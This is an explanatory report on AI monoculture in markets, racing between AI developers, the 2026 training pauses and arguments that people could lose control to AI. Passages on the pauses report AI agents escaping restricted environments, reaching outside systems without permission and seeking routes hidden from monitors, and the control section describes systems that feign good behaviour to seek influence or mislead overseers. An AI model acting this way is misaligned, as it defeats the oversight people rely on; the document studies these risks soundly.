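More recent theory suggests that the overall loss is usually limited. *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, by Peng and Garg, suggested that monoculture could be arbitrarily worse than a variety of methods. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms can choose freely whether to adopt the common technology. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves open whether this holds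 in other models. The loss in the example above is also small, at 2.5 percentage points.

However, a small loss in total welfare can include a very large loss for some people. Employers can fill nearly every post with a capable person while all rejecting the same good candidates. Limits on the total loss do not address how the errors are distributed.

Firms can also share a model without discarding information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* considers an ensemble, in which every firm uses the average of all the firms' separate estimates of a candidate. If ten estimates each have a typical error of 10 points and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 3 points. Every firm would then depend on one score, but it would be far more accurate than any of the ten. Averaging helps much less if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

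### How alike language models are

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 of them, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So et al., 2026) summarises the result as roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Part of the excess may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

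Ross and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the price gap explained, then compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models. What remained was more similar between more capable models. Capability and a shared provider together explained 48% to 58% of the variation in similarity, depending on the measure of capability, but a shared provider made no significant difference.

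If N models each have a remainder with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second, which is the floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance for one model at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010. The table applies the formula to these estimates.

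| Number of models | Variance of the average | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

The remainder is not the same as error, because the team subtracted only the response to the price gap and left in each model's response to price trends and analysts' views. Two competent traders would also react similarly to those, and Ross and colleagues accept that some of this behaviour may be well reasoned. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The finding about providers is particularly uncertain because Kim's much larger comparison, as Ross and colleagues summarise it, traced agreement on wrong answers to shared architectures.

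There is some evidence that people are better than language models at choosing differently from one another when rewarded for it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which both played games that offered such a reward. The people's choices diverged, while the models' choices stayed about as similar as before.

### Language models in simulated markets

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The models saw the current price and a noisy estimate of the true value, and decided how much to buy or sell. They traded alongside "noise traders", programs that bought and sold at random. Markets with only noise traders served as the baseline.

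When the models had accurate information, they stabilised the market, and the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the traders. When every trader was a copy of the same model, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's gap was smallest because it traded most heavily in response to a gap. Similar behaviour helped here because all the traders pushed the price towards the true value.

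The result reversed when every model also read eight pieces of market commentary claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. Say the true value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100. A trader who believes the estimate should buy, but one who thinks 120 is 25% too high will put the value at 96 and sell. In markets made up only of language models, the average gap grew to between five and seven times that of the noise traders. Haiku traded in the right direction 54% of the time, Gemini 68% and Sonnet 42%. With neutral commentary, all three had always done so.

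This was a severe test, because the commentary was unanimous and constant and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. The noise traders read nothing and so could not be misled, which makes them a poor substitute for real investors. Human traders who read the same commentary would have been a better comparison. Each market also contained copies of only one model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of similar models from the effect of identical false information. The experiment is good evidence that a shared source of news can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but much weaker evidence that more capable models make markets riskier.

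Other simulations suggest that market conditions matter as much as the models do. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, the models' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, as theories of monoculture would predict. Prices, capacities and ratings then responded to those choices, and whether the concentration lasted depended on these market conditions rather than on the mix of models. Traders can also coordinate for strategic reasons. Aldridge and Krawciw describe work by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs that learned by trial and error sustained collusive profits without communicating or being told to cooperate. In a later version, such programs stabilised prices in some markets and inflated bubbles together in others.

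### From simulations to real markets

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) summarises a December 2025 report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. The report identifies five features of AI that could amplify familiar weaknesses in finance, such as heavy debt or reliance on one supplier.

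| Feature of AI | How it could make a crisis worse |
|---|---|
| Concentration and entry barriers | Many institutions depend on a few providers and cannot easily switch if one fails |
| Model uniformity | Institutions take similar risks and react to a shock in the same way |
| Monitoring challenges | Supervisors cannot see exposures that pass through clients of clients |
| Overreliance and excessive trust | Users follow a model without checking it, then abandon it all at once when they discover an error |
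| Speed | Institutions react faster, and people have less time to stop a process that is going wrong |

They also warn that models learn little about disasters that are rare in their data. If many institutions' models underestimate the same risk, news about it could set off a run.

This is the advisers' expert judgement about what could happen, and they acknowledge that the effects of AI are uncertain. Current use is fairly cautious and still far from a market in which language models do all the trading. The advisers cite European regulators' findings that banks use AI most often for tasks like customer support and fraud detection, and that asset managers mainly use it to support decisions by people.

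Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, tried to estimate the danger from real data. They used 99.5 million quarterly records of what 10,957 American investment managers held between 2013 and 2024. Their model multiplies an extreme loss by

$$M = \frac{1}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{\phi\,\rho\,\beta}{\lambda'}$$

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, β is how strongly predictions affect what they predict, and λ′ measures how far trading moves prices. If β is zero, similar signals make prices more volatile but do not amplify extreme losses. Meng and Chen put φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, which gives r between 0.15 and 0.35. Extreme losses would then be 18–54% larger than without the feedback.

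These figures are partly estimates. The records list what managers held, not whether AI chose it, and Meng and Chen inferred the 70% adoption rate from the way holdings became more alike. Holdings could also converge for other reasons, such as more managers following the same index. One comparison does fit their theory. In periods of stress, the spread of returns widened by 41% among managers they classed as human-driven, but by a statistically insignificant 8% among those they classed as AI-driven. They concede that this is a weak test, because the data are quarterly and cover few crises.

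Two further papers are more useful for their reasoning than for their numbers. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated two trading agents and found that crowding could raise the risk of a joint drawdown, when both suffer large losses together, from 39.2% to 79.3%. They used only synthetic data and aimed to show that a firm could calculate such a risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues mathematically that adding more AI agents built on one model cannot remove the risk that the model is wrong. In their theory, monitoring after deployment doesn't remove it either, so institutions would have to limit their dependence on a single model beforehand. Both economists work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, and they stress that their parameters are illustrative.

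### What is lost by giving up a shared model

If every institution built its own model, many would build worse ones than a large vendor could, because small employers and banks have less data and fewer people who can test a model properly. Ten poor models with independent mistakes might give each candidate a better chance of at least one offer, but they would also produce many more wrong decisions.

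A shared model is also easier to inspect. Once Obermeyer and colleagues had found the bias in the hospital algorithm, its manufacturer could check its own data and test a correction. Having many developers gives little protection when their models all use the same proxy. If hundreds of hospitals had each built a model to predict cost, every model could have had the same fault, and researchers would have needed access to each one to prove it.

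The advantage lasts only as long as somebody inspects the model. Inspecting one model cannot show how often different employers reject the same person, and each employer sees only its own rejections. To measure this, a vendor, a regulator or a group of employers would have to compare decisions about the same applicants and count the good candidates who received no offers.

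## Competition between AI developers and the pauses of 2026

Banks and employers that buy a shared model depend on the precautions its developer took. The companies that build the most capable models compete with one another, and a company can lose its lead if a precaution delays a release. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, cited this pressure when it dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell short. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused some of their training anyway.

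### Why a race can lower safety

Competition can make products safer when customers notice the difference. If drivers pay more for cars that do well in crash tests, manufacturers have a reason to build them. But competition discourages precautions that take time and don't help a company win. A developer that spends an extra month testing a model bears the delay alone, while everyone benefits from the lower risk, including competitors who did not wait.

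Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

$$c - s$$

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions do not affect these probabilities.

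A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

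### An example with two teams

Suppose one team, the leader, has a capability of 0.8 and its rival has 0.5. Both teams know these capabilities, and their enmity is 0.5. If both take every precaution, the leader wins and there is no disaster. The leader's payoff is then 1 and the rival's is 0.5.

But the rival can do better by cutting its safety to just below 0.7, which gives it a slightly higher score than the leader. The rival then wins, with an expected payoff of about 0.7. To stay ahead, the leader has to give up some safety too, so the rival considers cutting further. The table shows how safety falls as this continues.

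| Leader's safety | Safety below which the rival wins | Rival's payoff if it wins | Rival's payoff if the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the last row the rival gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can stop there. More generally, if the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety s, the rival must cut its own safety to s − Δ to win. It has no reason to do so once s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that the leader's safety settles at

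$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or at 1 if Δ is larger than e. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. The leader's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.6 and the rival's from 0.5 to 0.3. Both would prefer the outcome in which both took full precautions, but the leader can't restore them alone without losing the race.

With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%. The same lead would be large enough for complete safety if enmity were 0.3 or less.

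### Number of teams, hostility and knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities the teams might have, and compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this resembles real AI research, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 1, so that dropping all precautions adds as much to a team's score as the largest possible gap in capability.

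| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nothing | Disaster if teams know their own capability | Disaster if teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater hostility between teams increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. With μ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, moving from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

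Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to take a risk. Knowing only their own capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing everybody's, depending on the other conditions. It is more dangerous in the first row of the table, but with two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both.

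The model predicts that a developer will take more precautions the further it is ahead of its rivals. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from each other's accidents. It also assumes that all teams agree about the risk and that a losing team can do no harm.

### Anthropic's revised policy

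Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone produce biological weapons, and the safeguards a model would need before it reached those capabilities. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

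Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the commitment. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused and others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

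This argument can be right, but it depends on an assumption about who is safer. Suppose that a company would win the race if it did not pause, and that its AI would then be safe with probability s. A pause would raise this to s′, but with probability q it would let a rival win, whose AI is safe with probability r. If r is below s′, the pause makes the world safer when

$$q < \frac{s' - s}{s' - r}$$

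If s is 0.8, s′ is 0.95 and r is 0.6, the company should pause unless the chance of losing its lead is above 43%. If the rival is as careful as the company was before the pause, so that r is also 0.8, the company should pause even if that chance is 99%. A developer that refuses to pause because it thinks pausing would be worse for the world must therefore believe that its rivals are more dangerous than it is. Developers can't all be right about this, though each of them can believe it.

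Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it considered the situation likely, not because it had tried to pause and been overtaken.

### Reasons that had little to do with rivals

Anthropic (2026) cited competition in its announcement, but also wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower studies were out of date by the time they finished, because more powerful models had appeared. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the unclear evidence persuaded few people.

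Some of the safeguards may also have been impossible to implement at the time. The announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that its highest standard for protecting a model against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company without competitors would have had the same difficulty, though it could have waited longer.

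Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a more personal account in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, the company could have been forced to stop for years if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but the rule gave its staff a reason to want a particular test result. Goodhart's law would predict trouble from such a rule, even if everyone applied it honestly.

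The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. The first version reserved this exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second made it easier to invoke. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first, but came to think that an honest statement of the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return.

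In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set nonbinding public safety goals. It also made promises that depend on its competitors. If it is about to develop a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon do so, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors after a revision in July.

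Under these promises, Anthropic would act much like the leader in the two-team example, which takes more precautions as its lead grows. The policy is therefore good evidence that Anthropic thinks it is in this kind of race, but not that this belief is correct.

### Whether every developer wants to slow down

Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain if all of them held back. But Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that today's conditions do not fit the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

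The race model can represent such a company. When the rival in the example has an enmity of 1, the leader's success is worth nothing to the rival, whether or not the leader takes precautions. The rival gains nothing from an agreement that makes the leader safer, so it has no reason to sign one. A company that doesn't believe in the danger would have no reason to sign either.

If Karnofsky is right, voluntary coordination will fail when it matters most, and only a rule that applies to unwilling companies will work. But he is pessimistic about what is politically possible. He wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's.

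### The pauses and how they ended

The pauses of 2026 followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents got around the limits of their test or training environments and accessed outside systems without permission. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

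In a post about its new security standards, OpenAI wrote that meeting them had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company has an interest in presenting its caution as expensive, and it gave no figure in the post. Even so, a developer that believed any delay was unacceptable would not have stopped for two weeks.

Anthropic also held back, announcing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a more costly decision by OpenAI to give up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its permissions.

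OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

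Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that its security overhaul was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

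These decisions count against the strongest claims about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Six months later, two companies slowed down without that help for weeks at a time.

The pauses are less of a problem for the race model, because a leader that stops for 11 days loses its place only if a rival is less than 11 days behind. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. It told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and further intrusions could have brought lawsuits or driven away customers. Much of the harm that would otherwise have been an externality had become a cost to the company. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have made commercial sense, since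 few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Competition seems to have shortened the companies' pauses but not prevented them. While OpenAI was holding back its largest run, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). No company has yet paused long enough for a competitor to overtake it, so it is still unknown whether any would.

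### Calls to slow down together

Some of the pressure for a coordinated slowdown came from inside the industry. Employees wrote the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own.

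The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported the replies. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Agreement was easiest on evaluators, a step that did not require anyone to slow down. An evaluator inside a company may delay some projects, but the company can keep training in the meantime.

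Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). This is a good argument if companies can be relied on to delay unsafe models by themselves, but a company delays a model because of risks it has noticed and would bear itself. The race model is about the risks that a company hasn't noticed or that would fall on others.

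The US president's position also matters to the companies that want to slow down. In the model, the team with the highest score wins even if every other team has agreed to be careful, so one capable company outside an agreement can undo it. Only a government could compel such a company to join, and the president did not want to. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported his refusal at the end of September, when he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies.

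### Telling a race from an excuse

A company that says competition forces it to take risks may be telling the truth, but the claim also lets it present a commercial choice as a necessity. It is hard to tell from a company's decision to keep training whether competition forced it, because a company that only wanted to grow would make the same decision.

A company that would slow down if its rivals did has a strong interest in a binding rule for everybody, while one that only uses its rivals as an excuse has reason to oppose the rule, because it would lose the excuse. A company's lobbying is therefore better evidence of its motives than its statements of concern. Williams and Freund apply this test to Anthropic and find that its efforts to obtain stronger regulation are real but seem to fall short of what its own argument requires. They acknowledge that the political climate makes this difficult.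 A large company might also support regulation because smaller competitors would struggle to comply, so the details of the rule matter too.

Competition also doesn't excuse a company for skipping precautions that would barely slow it down, and it is a poor explanation for why the company skipped them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither measure would have let a competitor take the lead.

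Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead is less useful as a test than it looks, because the company itself decides whether it has one. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions for its promises apply. A company that wanted to continue could nearly always find a reason to think a competitor was close. The promise would mean more if Anthropic stated beforehand how many months count as a significant lead and let someone else measure its lead.

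Outside evaluators working at several companies could do this. They could also check whether competitors' safeguards were good enough to trigger Anthropic's promise to match them. The race model suggests evaluators should be careful about what they pass on, because teams that learn how close their rivals are may take more risks. An evaluator could confirm that a rival had met an agreed safety standard without revealing how capable its next model was.

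## The argument that such failures could add up to a loss of human control

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause their training in 2026 because people still ran both companies. Some researchers think that people could gradually lose this ability to stop and change course, in markets and governments as well as in AI companies. The early steps of their argument closely resemble what happened in American hospitals, at Facebook and in the Dutch tax authority. The later steps, which determine whether the damage would be permanent, have no real precedent.

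### From measurable goals to lost control

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He assumes that developers have not solved intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. It then goes as follows:

1. Machine learning helps most with goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find out which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It cannot use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would make society better, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. As models improve, this gap widens.
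2. Institutions use the new tools to pursue measurable goals. A police force tries to reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security. At first this also makes people safer, but eventually it becomes easier to suppress complaints and hide failures than to prevent crime.
3. People notice the problems and repair them with better proxies and restrictions. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out good repairs themselves. They hand that job to machine learning too, and judge the repairs by something measurable.
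4. Large reforms would now lower the numbers that millions of automated systems are working to raise, so the systems' combined efforts push against reform. A country that gives the systems up falls behind economically and militarily, much as a cautious team loses in the race model.

People may never all agree that control has been lost. They would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed people could honestly disagree about whether things were going well. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He did not think it was the most likely future, and wrote in the comments that he expected people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

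| Step | What has happened on a small scale | What remains extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals benefit most | Twitter's ranking held users' attention with political tweets they did not want | The gap keeps widening as models improve |
| Institutions adopt proxies | Hospitals used cost for need, and the Dutch tax authority used money recovered for fraud prevented | Proxies come to guide most policing, lawmaking and business |
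| Proxies decide the repairs | Facebook judged changes to its ranking partly by their effect on the measure that had caused the trouble, and the Dutch government used missing letters to identify victims | People lose the ability to judge repairs themselves |
| Systems resist reform | None of the cases shows this | Automated systems block reform, and succeed |

The evidence gets weaker with each step of the argument. Wherever a bad measure had defenders, they were people, such as chief executives or ministers, whom others could in principle sue, outvote or persuade.

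Even the first step is less certain than it looks. When Obermeyer and colleagues used the same method to train a model on chronic conditions instead of cost, it served a harder goal better. How far the gap widens therefore depends partly on how much effort people put into measurement. The theorem that optimisers deplete whatever a proxy omits supports the second step, but it assumes an optimiser that controls everything, and no institution has close to that much control.

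### Systems that seek influence

Christiano also describes a more sudden route to losing control. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake could score well, because doing what its developers reward is a good way to gain influence. Tests for good behaviour may not remove such systems, since a system that only appears well behaved would also pass.

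These systems might do useful work for years before a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack made a few of them fail. The disruption would push others outside the conditions they were trained for, causing more failures. Once people could no longer recover from such a cascade, influence-seeking systems would have no further reason to cooperate. People could also lose control without a visible disaster. Military leaders might, for example, give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignored it.

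In the slow decline, each system pursues the proxy that people set as its target, whereas in the sudden breakdown some systems pursue influence instead. Christiano thinks the first could turn into the second, and that there is no sharp boundary between a system that follows a badly broken proxy and one that ignores its proxy.

A commenter on his post doubted that the systems would fail together. The commenter argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another, and compared them to world leaders, who could all launch coups tomorrow but don't. Another commenter replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords at around the same time without much coordination. The first commenter then conceded that a joint revolt would be fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries, but thought it would be difficult for systems as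 powerful as companies.

The incidents that led to the pauses of 2026 showed that AI agents can get around restrictions while working on a task, but not that an agent would behave well for years to gain power later.

### Companies that no longer need people

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, worries about processes that no single person or system steers. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an account of one such process, which they call a "production web". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes this account.

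Suppose a steelmaker's purchasing software can agree a contract in seconds. It will tend to buy from a mine whose software responds immediately rather than one whose managers meet once a week. The slower mine loses orders until its managers delegate the decision to software too. If this happens along the whole supply chain, automated mines, steelmakers and machine builders could end up trading mainly with one another. People would neither work for these companies nor buy from them, so the companies would have no commercial reason to protect people from pollution or shortages. This could happen even if each company's software did exactly what its managers had asked for.

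In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would die out through a gradual handover of this kind. This is his personal judgement and cannot be calculated from the production web scenario.

The companies would presumably still have human owners, who could ask for dividends or tell the software to stop. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. Ownership may therefore not preserve influence when the economy grows quickly. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, so their decline is weaker evidence that all owners could lose control to machines.

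### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to society as a whole. People influence large institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do so without trying, because the institutions cannot run without their work. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy and consumer spending about 70%, so companies mostly earn money by employing people to make things that people want. If AI did most of the work, people would have less money to spend, and their strikes and boycotts would be less effective.

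A made-up example shows how this could change a government's incentives. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate and spends 5% of its revenue on schools. Without the schools, workers would eventually produce and earn 20% less, while other income would stay the same. If wages are a share w of all income, closing the schools saves money when

$$0.2\,w < 0.05$$

With wages at 60% of income, closing the schools would save the government 5% of its revenue but lose it 12%, so even a selfish ruler would keep them open. If AI reduced wages to 10% of income, the loss would be only 2%, and he could profit by closing them. Closing them becomes profitable when wages fall below 25% of income.

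A government that needs votes would still have a reason to fund schools. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but do vote. Kulveit and colleagues think the protection that voting gives citizens rests partly on the state's need for them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. For example, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey. Kulveit and colleagues also point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. These states are a real parallel on a smaller scale, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that losing the need for taxpayers is more dangerous where democratic institutions are already weak.

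Their argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them have tended to die out with those communities. An idea that AI systems create and pass on among themselves would not face this limit. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and users could easily prompt some models from other companies to imitate it. The harm was small, and Sydney spread because people found it interesting.

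Kulveit and colleagues caution against relying on the state to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the state, because a remedy in one place can create a weakness in another. If AI replaces most workers, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes how automation could leave people unable to afford basic needs, and concludes that much of the effort to manage this risk would have to go into meeting those needs. That would prevent destitution but would not restore people's bargaining power.

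Kulveit and colleagues distinguish these two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Early experience could be a poor guide to which outcome is coming. In a simplified model the paper adapts from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so voters might see several good years just before the worst ones.

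### Why people might not correct the drift

Institutions have corrected serious failures before. Courts turned against the Dutch repayment rules and Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2019, although both had already done great damage. Those errors were simple enough for an ombudsman or a tribunal member to understand. It would be harder to correct an error that nobody could explain, in a system whose published results all looked good.

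Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, lists five obstacles to correcting such failures. An organisation that gives up a profitable system falls behind those that keep it. People who profit from the system lobby against new rules. The measured results keep improving, so there is real disagreement about whether anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the system and stops training people who could replace it. Finally, the system works against change, for instance by misleading the people who oversee it. In Clarke's account, the first three obstacles explain why people would keep handing more decisions to such systems, and the last two how the result could become permanent. Rohin Shah replied that society's dependence and the system's opposition were also his main reasons for expecting it to be permanent.

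One of Clarke's precedents is the spread of farming. It arguably made the average person's life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, poor diets and hard labour. But farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours, and after some generations the farmers could no longer have fed themselves by hunting and gathering.

Clarke's other main example is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars against tribes that had them, so each chief had good reason to trade land for weapons. The trade also made Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. Once the settlers were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

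Neither precedent matches the slow decline very well. Farming was almost impossible to give up, but farmers still decided what to do with their farms. Māori did lose much of their control over the country's future, but they lost it to people who wanted their land and were prepared to fight for it.

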